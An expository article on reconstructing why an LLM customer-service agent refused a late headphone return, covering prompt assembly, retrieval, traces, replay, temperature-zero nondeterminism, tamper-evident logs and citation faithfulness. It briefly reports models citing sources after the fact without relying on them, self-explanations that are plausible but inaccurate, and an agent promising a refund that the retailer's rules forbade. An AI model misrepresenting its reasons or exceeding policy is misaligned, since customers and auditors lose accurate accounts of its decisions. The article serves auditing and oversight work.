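# Explaining After the Fact Why a Generative Customer-Service Agent Gave an Answer

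## What would explain a service agent's answer?

A service agent is software, built on a large language model, that answers a company's customers or acts for them, for example by looking up orders, explaining rules or starting refunds. The model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. The company often rents it from a supplier and cannot inspect it. Explaining an answer after the fact means finding out, once the customer has received it, why the agent gave that answer rather than another. Customers ask for this when they feel wronged, and supervisors, auditors and courts may ask too. By then the company has only what it stored at the time and what it can learn by running the system again.

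Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her headphones arrived 35 days ago and that she wants to return them. The service agent replies that the shop can't accept them because it only takes returns within 30 days of delivery, and it cites the help-centre article on returns. This answer is difficult to explain because the 30-day limit has several possible sources. It appears both in the article and in the list of business rules that the shop places in front of every conversation. Return windows of 30 days are also so common in retail that the model's training text must have been full of them, and the model would quite likely produce the number 30 for a shop it had no information about.

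The agent may have refused because of the article, as the citation suggests, but the reply would look exactly the same if the number had come from either of the other two places.

### How the reply comes about

A model's context is all the text it receives for one answer. Several programs assemble this text before the model starts writing, and others may check the draft afterwards.

The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions and business rules that a company places before every conversation. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks on which researchers test agents, includes a public example for a retailer. Its rules require the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. Before changing an order, the agent must list the details and wait for an explicit yes.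 The rules also include the line "You should deny user requests that are against this policy." According to *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), which uses the same policy to train agents, the policy is 1,158 words long, and the system message also describes 15 tools. The 30-day limit in the headphones case would be one line in a prompt of that size.

What happens next to the customer's message depends on the product. *The Fin AI Engine* is Intercom's own account of the steps its service agent, Fin, follows. The software first filters out requests that the agent should not answer. It also rewords the message for searching and checks whether it should trigger a preset workflow or a "Custom Answer" configured in advance. The rewording is easy to overlook, but it can change the answer. If the customer had mentioned that the left earpiece crackles and the rewording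 had left that out, the search would have found the article on returns and missed the one on faulty goods. The refusal would then trace back to a sentence written by the software, not by the customer or staff.

The search is part of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a knowledge base and puts the passages it finds into the model's input before the model answers. Fin's knowledge base can hold help-centre articles, PDFs, web pages and past conversations. Intercom's product page also describes a reranking step that scores the passages, moves outdated ones down and keeps the best. So an article can be in the knowledge base and never reach the model.

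An agent can also have the right article in its context and still get the outcome wrong. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank whose support agent has to find its rules among 698 documents. A task requires 18.6 of those documents on average, plus between nine and ten tool calls. The best system tested completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single try. When the models received the necessary documents without having to search, the best score rose only to 39.7%. The tasks were deliberately hard and the models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

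Besides retrieved passages, the context holds the conversation so far, any stored memory (such as notes from the customer's earlier contacts) and the results of tools. Tools are functions the model can call, such as an order lookup. In the set-up of Shi and colleagues, the agent cannot see the bank's database directly and must infer its state from tool results and what the customer writes. The agent in the headphones case also relies on a tool result. Its refusal depends on the number 35 as much as on the number 30, and the 35 is wrong if the lookup returned the dispatch date but the shop's rule counts from delivery.

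The model then writes the reply one token at a time, each token being a word or piece of a word. At each step, a neural network takes the context and the reply so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the network and the sampler as separate mechanisms, which makes it possible to ask precisely what would have followed if the sampler had drawn a different token. At the sampler's neutral setting, a token with score ℓ(a) is e^(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)) times as probable as one with score ℓ(b), so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

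Each sampled token becomes part of the text used to choose the next one, so an early token can determine much of the reply. After the word "Unfortunately", a refusal is nearly certain. Because tokens are sampled, the same context can also produce different replies on different days. In a clear case like the headphones, mostly the wording will vary, but in a borderline case the decision can change too.

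Finally, a check on the output can explain an answer. According to Intercom, software compares the draft with the customer's question and with the company's support content. If the draft fails, Fin tells the customer that it cannot answer and passes the case to staff. Other designs put the check between the model and the action. *LedgerAgent* (2026) follows one τ²-Bench task in which a customer returns a tablet and wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, although she paid with a gift card. The retailer's rules allow a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. The agent promised the Mastercard refund anyway, but a separate policy layer blocked the action and sent the reason back to the model. The block explains why the customer did not get her money on the card, since the model had been about to refund it there.

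It is a simplification to speak of "the model", because an agent can use several. OpenAI published a diagram of Fin that shows six stages, from search to validation, each with specialised language models. If the company records the inputs, searches, tool calls, outputs and version numbers across these stages, that record is the trace of the answer.

### The scripted bot

Older, scripted customer-service bots follow a decision tree that staff wrote. Such a bot asks for the order number, looks up the delivery date, checks whether more than 30 days have passed, and sends one of two prepared texts. The path through the tree fully explains the answer. The refusal came from the branch for "more than 30 days", and anyone who reads the tree can see that a delivery six days later or a 40-day limit would have changed it.

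*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business software, specifies a flow of this kind for a retail return. The customer gives an ID, a PIN, the order number and a reason. A gate rejects orders that have not arrived or have already been returned, and out-of-scope requests get a fixed refusal. But a classifier first decides which branch a message enters. If that classifier was trained on examples, we still have to explain why it sent the message to that branch.

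Commercial products mix scripted and generated answers. When Fin sends a Custom Answer, the explanation is nearly as simple as the scripted bot's, because people set the text and the trigger in advance and can be asked about them. Nobody wrote a branch for a freely generated reply. Instead, a network with billions of adjustable numbers computes probabilities from the context, and the system samples the reply from them.

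### Four questions in one

"Why did the agent refuse?" can mean at least four things: what text the model received, what supports the answer, what affected the answer, or whether the answer complies with the shop's rules. Each of these questions requires different evidence.

If the shop kept a trace, it can list everything the model received. For the headphones, this was the system prompt with its 30-day line, the returns article as it stood that day, the result of the order lookup and the customer's message. Even a complete list will omit parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any document. This knowledge could also have influenced the reply, but it is stored in the network's weights and doesn't pass through a search or a log.

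Source attribution means naming a document that supports a statement. It requires comparing two texts but no access to the model. The returns article and the system prompt both support the claim that the limit is 30 days, but so would an internal memo that the agent never received, or one that staff wrote the following week. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution and distinguishes it from contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that influenced the model's output. Researchers had been using "attribution" for both. In the paper's running example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A web page with that figure corroborates the answer, whether or not the page influenced the model. According to the paper, fact-checking against outside sources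 "does little to explain why the model generated such an output". The paper is mainly about influence from training data, but the distinction also applies to documents in the context.

What made a difference to the answer is the causal question. A causal explanation shows what made the answer come out as it did, in the sense that changing it would have changed the answer or the answer's probability. The obvious way to look for one is to remove part of the context, run the model again and measure how the probability of the answer shifts, which researchers call ablation. Suppose the shop does this for the headphones, a hundred runs for each version of the context, and gets these invented results:

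| Return limit in the context | Refusals in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| 30 days in the article and in the system prompt | 97 |
| 30 days in the system prompt only | 96 |
| 30 days in the article only | 95 |
| no limit in either | 70 |
| 60 days in both | 2 |

The last row shows that the limit has a very large effect on the answer. Removing it from only the article or only the system prompt changes almost nothing, because the other copy is still there, so someone who ran only those two tests might wrongly conclude that neither text mattered. When both copies are removed, the model still refuses most of the time because of its general knowledge of shops. These results support the statement "she was refused because the limit is 30 days" well, but they hardly support "she was refused because of the article", even though the reply cites the article.

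An answer can also depend on instructions that nobody would think to cite. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) simulated return requests to service agents with different assigned personalities. In all four models they tested, agents with a "direct" persona denied refunds most often and agents with a "very helpful" one least often. The association was modest (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), and it may not hold for a plain 35-day return, because the policy was unclear on the requests they used. Still, a line about tone in a system prompt may affect who gets a refund, and citations would not reveal this.

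One can often tell whether an answer complies with the rules without knowing what caused it. Thirty-five is more than thirty, so the refusal complies. This reasoning is a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, defines a justification as showing why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it. When an agent takes an action, such as refunding or cancelling something, the corresponding concept is the policy basis, which is the rule in the visible record under which it took the action.

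Whether an answer complies with the shop's rules is a separate question from what caused it. If the model ignored its context and produced "30 days" from its general knowledge of shops, the refusal complies by luck, and the same habit will produce a wrong answer at a shop where the limit is 60 days. If the model instead relied faithfully on a returns article that the shop had forgotten to update, the answer breaks the rules even though it cites its source correctly.

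The rules aren't always clear either. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a developer has to write the agent's policy from case transcripts, email archives, website captures and slide decks supplied by a simulated head of customer support at an online retailer. Some of the records disagree, and a few rules are known only to the manager. If our shop's support lead has always accepted returns up to a week after the limit, the refusal complies with the article, but staff would have decided differently.

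Even a single written policy can leave it unclear whether an answer complies. Borkakoty and colleagues tested this with Amazon's public return policy, where a phrase like "unused condition" has several readings. They wrote 40 return requests that each depend on an ambiguous clause and combined them with ten simulated customers to make 400 scenarios. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of them. Repeated runs of the same model agreed between 28.6% of the time (the open model GPT-OSS-120B) and 69.5% (GPT-4.1). The researchers chose the requests for their ambiguity, so these figures don't show how often models disagree on ordinary returns. Human annotators who reviewed ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. In such cases, whether the agent complied has more than one defensible answer, so telling the customer that "the agent followed our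 policy" explains little.

### Correct, faithful and merely plausible

The citation under the headphones reply makes it easy to confuse two of these questions, the one about support and the one about difference. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those retrieved into the context and had a causal effect on the statement.

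Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. It receives one document that says the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife, then answers "Berlin" and cites the first. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have had the answer from training, as any large language model would, and then attached a document that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. Both processes produce identical outputs. Something looks wrong only if the model cites the nightlife document, because the citation is then also incorrect. In an experiment with one commercial model, they found signs of post-rationalization in up to 57% of the citations in one of their test conditions.

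For the headphones, the trace can show that the article was in the context, and reading the article confirms that it supports the 30-day limit. Neither shows whether the article caused the answer, and inspecting the reply more closely will not either. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish two questions: "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" Common automatic citation checks address only the first. Van Dort and Heuss also argue that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs, so one has to look inside the model. That is plainly right for a single reply, but it seems too strong when a company can rerun the system with an altered article, because a change in the answer is then some evidence of influence. Reruns are less useful for showing how the article influenced the answer, and in particular whether the model attached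 the citation because it had used the article or for a separate reason, such as matching words.

Wallat and colleagues propose a condition of the rerun type. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, a model that had truly relied on it should either give a different answer or reach the same answer another way, for instance from other evidence or from memory. The second possibility makes the headphones case hard to judge. If someone changes the article's limit to 45 days and leaves the system prompt's at 30, a refusal proves little, because the model may have switched from the article to the system prompt. The definition also doesn't specify how large the causal effect has to be, so it doesn't settle whether the citation is faithful in the invented table, where the article's limit raised the number of refusals from 96 to 97.

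Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind the model's output. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so strict faithfulness is out of reach in practice, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input than to expect a yes or no.

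Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of plausible explanations with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that he takes for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, worse than none, because the judge acts on it. They also describe a fictional system that highlights words in its input as the grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they could infer from a sensible-looking highlight that the output is probably correct, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. So satisfied customers, or staff who make fewer mistakes, do not show that an agent's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that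 people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

They are just as wary of the claim that a system needs no such test because it is interpretable by design. They write that this claim should be verified like any other. The same applies when a service agent's maker says that the agent must have used its citations because it writes them while it answers. The distinction also applies to what an agent says about itself. A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer, and a chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Either can be convincing without being accurate.

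Companies will tend to supply plausible explanations because it is in their interest. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining, not as a property of the explanation. A shop that wants the headphones complaint to go away has good reason to point to the article, because it is short, public and easy to understand, and it supports the refusal.

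Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work on cited answers often used "faithfulness" to mean only that the cited documents support the answer. A high "faithfulness score" in a product brochure may therefore mean only that the documents agree with the answers, which is citation correctness.

### Why this answer rather than which other?

Even if the shop could rerun its agent as often as it liked and look inside the model, it would still have to decide what it was explaining. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports wide agreement among philosophers and psychologists that a "why" question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. The event that happened is the fact, and the alternative the questioner had in mind is the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut. It is useless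 when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) showed that the same holds for a language model's choice of words. Given the text "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, a small, early model, continued with "barking". Standard methods for finding the most influential input word tend to pick out the one just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why an "-ing" form follows, but not much else. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" and not "crying", their method picked out "dog". For "barking" and not "walking", it picked out "stop". The model, input and output were the same each time, but the explanation changed with the foil.

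The explanation for the headphones refusal likewise depends on the alternative it is compared with. The agent refused rather than granting a refund because of the 30-day limit, the delivery date and the standing instruction to deny requests that break the rules. The limit does not explain why the agent refused rather than transferring the customer to staff. For that, one would look at the instructions on when to transfer. The choice of "Unfortunately" over "I'm sorry" probably came from an instruction about tone, or just from random sampling. To explain why the reply cites the returns article rather than the terms of sale, one would start with the search and reranking, which do not affect whether the customer gets a refund.

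The customer may also be comparing the answer with a real case. Perhaps a friend returned the same headphones on day 35 last month and got a refund. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes questions like this, in which both events took place, from those in which the foil is only something the questioner expected. Answering this kind of question requires different evidence, because someone has to compare two traces and find what differed, whether that was the article's version, the model's version, a note in the friend's account or chance. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* cites a useful condition from the philosopher Lipton, that the two cases should have a largely similar history so that the differences stand out.

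Researchers have begun to apply the idea to modern systems. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that act under written rules, and explains an action by identifying the undesirable result the alternative would have had. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, trace the difference in score between a wrong token and a better one back to parts of the input. They needed pairs in which swapping that one token was enough for the model to continue correctly, and they found clean pairs in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The method gave informative results for some of those. A refusal to take back headphones is spread over a whole sentence, and there may be no single token that would have changed the decision.

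The same survey cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes ask "why" without a comparison in mind because they want the whole uninterrupted chain of events, often out of curiosity. An auditor may want that, and a good trace comes close to providing it. But according to the survey, showing people a chain of causes does not by itself explain anything to them, and a customer with unwanted headphones has little use for a log of searches and scores. She expected a refund, so she is owed an explanation of why the agent refused it instead of granting it. The shop can look for that explanation without learning why the agent wrote "Unfortunately".

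## What can be reconstructed from the records?

To explain the answer, staff start with the trace, which is usually all that remains of the original run. With a good trace, they can see weeks later what the model received and what the software around it did. They can also send the same text to the model again and see whether it still refuses.

### What a complete trace holds

A trace has to cover every stage that could have changed the reply. For the headphones refusal, the shop would need these parts:

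| Part of the trace | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Exact text sent to the model, with system prompt, conversation and stored memory | Whether the 30-day rule was in the instructions that day, and in what words |
| Retrieved passages that entered the context | Whether the model received the returns article at all |
| Passages the search found but dropped | Whether an article on faulty goods lost out in the ranking |
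| Article versions of that day | Whether the article said 30 days when the agent cited it |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the 35 days ran from delivery or from dispatch |
| Model version and settings | Whether the friend who got a refund dealt with a different model |
| Decisions of filters and checks | Whether the model wrote the refusal, or a check blocked a draft that accepted the return |
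| Final message | What the customer actually read |

The final message and a list of cited articles may not be enough to explain an answer. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) warn that the final answer often doesn't show where a difference between runs arose. They recommend logging the context as the software assembled it, retries, and changes to the agent's stored state. Memory needs particular care because the agent overwrites it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, an auditor without a recorded history can inspect only the memory's current state and has to guess which record caused a past action.

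A log entry can also lack the details needed to check an answer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. If the shop's trace shows only that the agent looked up the order, nobody can check the 35 days. The paper treats "undecidable" as a third possible result of a compliance check, next to "comply" and "violate". It proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the record cannot show whether the agent followed the rule, however many events are logged. If the log omits the delivery date, for example, nobody can use it to check any refusal under the 30-day rule.

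Gaps in the trace are also hard to interpret. If there is no entry for the output check, either the check never ran or the logging failed. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary to distinguish the two, and they consider the measurement an open problem.

Storing the whole knowledge base with every conversation would be wasteful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that a trace instead hold references to stored content, or the exact query and the identities of the items it returned. The shop could keep each version of the returns article once and put its identifier in every trace that used it. This works only as long as the shop keeps the old versions.

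The records must also be linked. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 run records from agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor searched for requested pieces of evidence, with the same number of lookups each time. When the files were organised by stage and linked, it found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2% when the same files were unorganised and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no decisions could be replayed in either case. A patient human might do better with unorganised files than a model limited to a fixed number of lookups. The replay also reused the agent's saved proposal, so it tested the checks around the model, not whether the model would make the same proposal again.

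### What logging standards ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data so that different tools can read one another's records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to a model, where a span is the record of one step. The conventions always require the names of the operation and the provider. They require the name of the requested model and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws, only if the request includes them. The temperature, the exact model that answered and the token counts are "recommended".

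The system instructions, the messages sent to the model, the model's output and the definitions of its tools are all "opt-in" fields. Software may also let users filter or truncate the messages. A shop that recorded everything except the opt-in fields could look up the headphones call and find the model's name, the temperature and the number of tokens, but not the text of the article, the rules or the reply.

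The main reason is privacy, as the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal information. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* already required any software that captured prompts to let users turn the capture off. That is sensible for monitoring speed and cost, where the standard began. The database vendor Greptime (2026) says that the working group started in April 2024 with the model's name, token usage and response time, and that version 1.37 later reorganised how chat history is recorded.

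OpenTelemetry gives the status of these conventions as "Development", so they can still change. It has since moved them to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Whether a company can reconstruct an answer depends on which optional fields it switched on and how long it keeps them, so a claim that its agent "follows OpenTelemetry" is little evidence that it can. The same questions apply to vendors' trace products and legal logging duties.

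### Why a complete trace still lacks the reason

If the shop stored everything in the table, the trace shows that the search returned the article, the lookup returned a delivery date, and the model wrote a refusal. It doesn't show how much the article or the date influenced the refusal.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify the connections in a trace by how they can be established. The software can log directly that a step used a document or produced a message. A person or machine has to judge whether the document supports the message. The agent can also declare a connection, for instance by citing a source, but Wang and colleagues consider this the weakest kind. Establishing that the message causally depended on the document usually takes an experiment such as ablation. They don't count order in time as a connection. The agent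 fetched the article before it refused, but it had also fetched the order record and possibly three articles about headphone care, so the sequence alone doesn't show which of these, if any, influenced the refusal.

A trace is much better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. If the returns article never entered the context, the model cannot have read the 30-day limit there during this conversation. A missing article could still explain the answer. For example, an article on faulty goods might have led to a refund if the model had seen it. To notice this, the shop needs a list of the passages that the search dropped.

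tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a blog post about a denied refund, explains why engineers often miss the gap. When they debug a bad run, they read the policy and the prompt and infer the reasoning in their own heads. The inference may well be right, but it comes from the engineer and not from the log. Adding the model's recorded reasoning text doesn't close the gap either, since Wang and colleagues count that text as something the model wrote and not as an observation of how it reached the answer.

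### Running the agent again

Replay means running the agent, or part of it, again from the recorded inputs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on its author's own open-source recorder for agents, shows that the word covers quite different procedures. In the recorder's "mocked" replay, the program runs again but receives the model's old answers from the file. This can reveal a fault in the software around the model, but nothing about the model's decision, because the model itself does not run again. The "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact repetition.

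To learn about the model, the shop has to hold everything else fixed. It sends the model the stored context, articles and lookup results, and has it generate a new reply. Seyedkazemi Ardebili regards even this as a new experiment, not a reproduction, because the companies that host models change them.

Random sampling is the most obvious reason why the new reply may differ. The temperature setting controls how much it matters, because the software divides every token's score by the temperature before sampling. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at the neutral temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. Dividing by zero is impossible, so at temperature zero the software normally takes the token with the highest score.

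A sampled answer can in principle be repeated exactly, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will write the same text if the weights, the context, the software, the numerical calculations and the state of the generator all match. A shop that rents its model controls few of these. Some suppliers accept a seed, which sets the generator's starting state, but they may promise only their best effort to repeat the output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) checked thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found rare discrepancies, mostly at a small number of token positions.

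### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but does not guarantee that the same prompt will produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights are public. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All of the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

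The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and for speed it splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The effect is usually far too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can decide which is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

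Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, about 62% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. It also describes LLM-42, which generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes the parts that fail, so it mainly slows the requests that need to be repeatable. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists vLLM, another program for running models, as also offering batch-independent calculation.

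The Feynman test used one prompt and one model, so 80 is not a general rate. It also counted texts as different if a single word differed. In a case as clear as the headphones refusal, such differences would rarely change the decision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues for measuring token probabilities directly, because comparing texts misses shifts between runs that leave the visible text unchanged. Such shifts may matter once the temperature is above zero.

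Usually only a shop that runs its own model can turn on deterministic calculation, and doing so helps only with answers given afterward. If the original refusal came from ordinary sampling under an unknown server load, a deterministic rerun produces a repeatable answer, but not necessarily the original one. Setting the temperature to zero for the replay has a similar drawback. It selects the most likely token at each step, so it doesn't show how often the model would have refused at the temperature used for the customer's conversation.

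### When the original conditions are gone

A replay also needs the original model. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the model the company requested and the one that answered. Their examples are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", and only the longer name identifies a particular version. If the shop stored just the short name, it cannot tell whether the supplier changed the model between the refusal and the complaint. Even the exact name isn't always enough, since Hydari and Iqbal note that suppliers may also change the systems behind the service. Once a supplier has retired the version, the shop can only test its successor, and a refusal by the successor is very weak evidence about the original decision.

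Changes to help centre articles cause the same problem, but it is easier to avoid. If the shop has since extended its limit to 45 days, a replay that searches the live help centre will find the new article, and the agent will probably accept the return. This shows what the agent would tell a customer today. To investigate the complaint, staff have to bypass the search and give the agent the passages stored on the day.

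Privacy is harder, because the shop may have to delete some records, including the customer's own messages. Some recorders keep only a digest, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if the text changes. With a digest of the lookup result, the shop could confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine, but it cannot recover the delivery date from the digest. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder stores some tool results this way at its lower settings, and mocked replay cannot use those results.

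Deleting selected fields loses less information than deleting the whole record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a structured trace makes sensitive fields identifiable, so a company can restrict, encrypt or remove each one separately. The shop could remove the customer's name and address and keep the delivery date. In a replay, the model would then receive slightly different text, which is unlikely to change an answer about a return window but might change one about shipping. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder also has a "legal hold" that blocks deletion while in force, and a shop would want to place one as soon as a customer disputes an answer.

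### What twenty replays can show

Suppose the case had been less clear. The returns article allows late returns "in special circumstances", and the customer had written that she spent a week in hospital. The agent refused the return. The shop still has the full context and the same model version, so staff rerun the case 20 times at the original settings and get 14 refusals and 6 acceptances. These numbers are invented.

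The observed refusal rate is 70%, but 20 runs are few, and the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. It contains every rate for which the observed result would lie within z standard errors, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If p is the observed rate and n the number of runs, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 0.668 and the distance to each end is 0.187, which gives a range of about 48% to 85%. The shop therefore can't be confident that the agent refuses more than half the time. With 200 runs and 140 refusals, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

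This shows that the agent does not decide consistently given this context, so two customers with the same story could get different outcomes. That is a reason to rewrite the clause on special circumstances or to send such cases to staff. Hydari and Iqbal recommend repeated measurement wherever variation is expected, and they separate differences in wording from differences in action. Staff should therefore count decisions and ignore phrasing, and they must settle beforehand whether a transfer to a human counts as a refusal.

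The shop can learn much less from the replays about the one answer the customer received. That answer was a refusal, and no later run can show which random draws led to it. If the replay conditions match the original ones, the shop can fairly tell her that the same request might well have succeeded on another attempt. It should not tell her that the refusal was "70% due to the policy", because a refusal rate does not measure how much each cause contributed. All 20 runs used the same context, so they cannot show whether the 30-day line, the vague clause or the model's general habits produced the refusals. To find out, the shop would have to change the context and compare the results.

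Even if all 20 runs had ended in refusal, the Wilson interval for the refusal rate would still extend down to about 84%. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the service had stored the first reply and returned it for the next 19 requests, the shop would have only one observation.

### Proof that nobody altered the record

When a customer disputes an answer, the shop holds the evidence and has an interest in the outcome, so she may reasonably ask how she can know that nobody edited the trace. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, entries can only be added. The third links records by digests, so that altering one entry breaks the chain after it. The fourth uses digital signatures that outsiders can check.

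This protection doesn't have to slow the agent down noticeably. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, linked record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to answer. Such protection still seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues found no tamper-evidence, signing or attestation reported for the tracing systems they reviewed. The shop also has to add the protection when it makes the record, because a signature added the week after the complaint doesn't show that the entry was unchanged until then.

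Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report distinguishes what each form of proof establishes. A signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the content, but not who that person was. A timestamp shows when the record existed, if the reader has reason to trust the service that issued it. An entry in an append-only log shows the record's position relative to the others. Verification software can also fail, and he discloses that one part of his own system used to report tampered files as valid.

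A sealed trace can still be incomplete or wrong. By default, his recorder lets the agent continue if recording fails, so the trace can have gaps. If the order system returned the wrong delivery date for the headphones, the sealed trace will contain that wrong date.

An unaltered record also does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce the decision. If the supplier has since retired the model, a shop with a signed trace can prove what the model received but cannot run it again. Another shop might run its own model deterministically and repeat its answers exactly, but if it keeps its traces in an ordinary database, it cannot show an outsider that it is feeding in the original context. The signed trace is generally more useful in a dispute. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing how a process arrived at a result does not require repeating the model's run,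 as long as the record keeps the inputs, the outside interactions, the checks and the outcome. With that record, an auditor can verify that the agent had the 30-day rule and a delivery date 35 days earlier, even if no one can reproduce the refusal.

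## Does a cited article show where the answer came from?

The trace of the headphones refusal doesn't show which text the model relied on, but the reply cites the help-centre article on returns. How much that citation reveals about the cause of the refusal depends partly on how the software produced it. Researchers have tested citations by copying words from a model's answer into a passage that has little to do with it, running the model again and checking whether it now cites that passage.

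### How software makes citations

In one common design, the model writes citations as part of its answer. In the other, it writes an answer without citations, and a later step looks for matching documents. Saxena and Gaur (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two on four datasets. Adding citations afterwards covered more of the answer, with competitive correctness and moderate speed. Citing during writing was more precise but slower. These results concern citation correctness, so a company could have good reasons to prefer either design and still learn nothing about what caused an answer.

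Commercial platforms produce citations in different ways. At ServiceNow, which sells software for service desks, the language model generates the citations, and the links come from the output of its tools. The example code in Salesforce's developer guide *Get Started with Citations in Apex* sets the citation mode to "post_generation". An older Salesforce reference page, *Prompt Template Actions*, lists only that mode and "off". Developers can also set a citation in advance so that an action always returns it. If the shop had done this for its returns action, the article would appear under every refusal, whatever the model had used.

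*RAG Citations*, by the AI company Cohere, describes two citation modes. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer and then adds the citations, while in "fast" mode it inserts them as it writes. "Accurate" refers to how precisely the citation markers line up with the text of the answer, and doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the cited documents. Microsoft's *Cohere Command R 08-2024*, a catalogue page for one of Cohere's models, describes the accurate mode in more detail. The model predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which of them it will cite, writes the answer and then inserts the markers.

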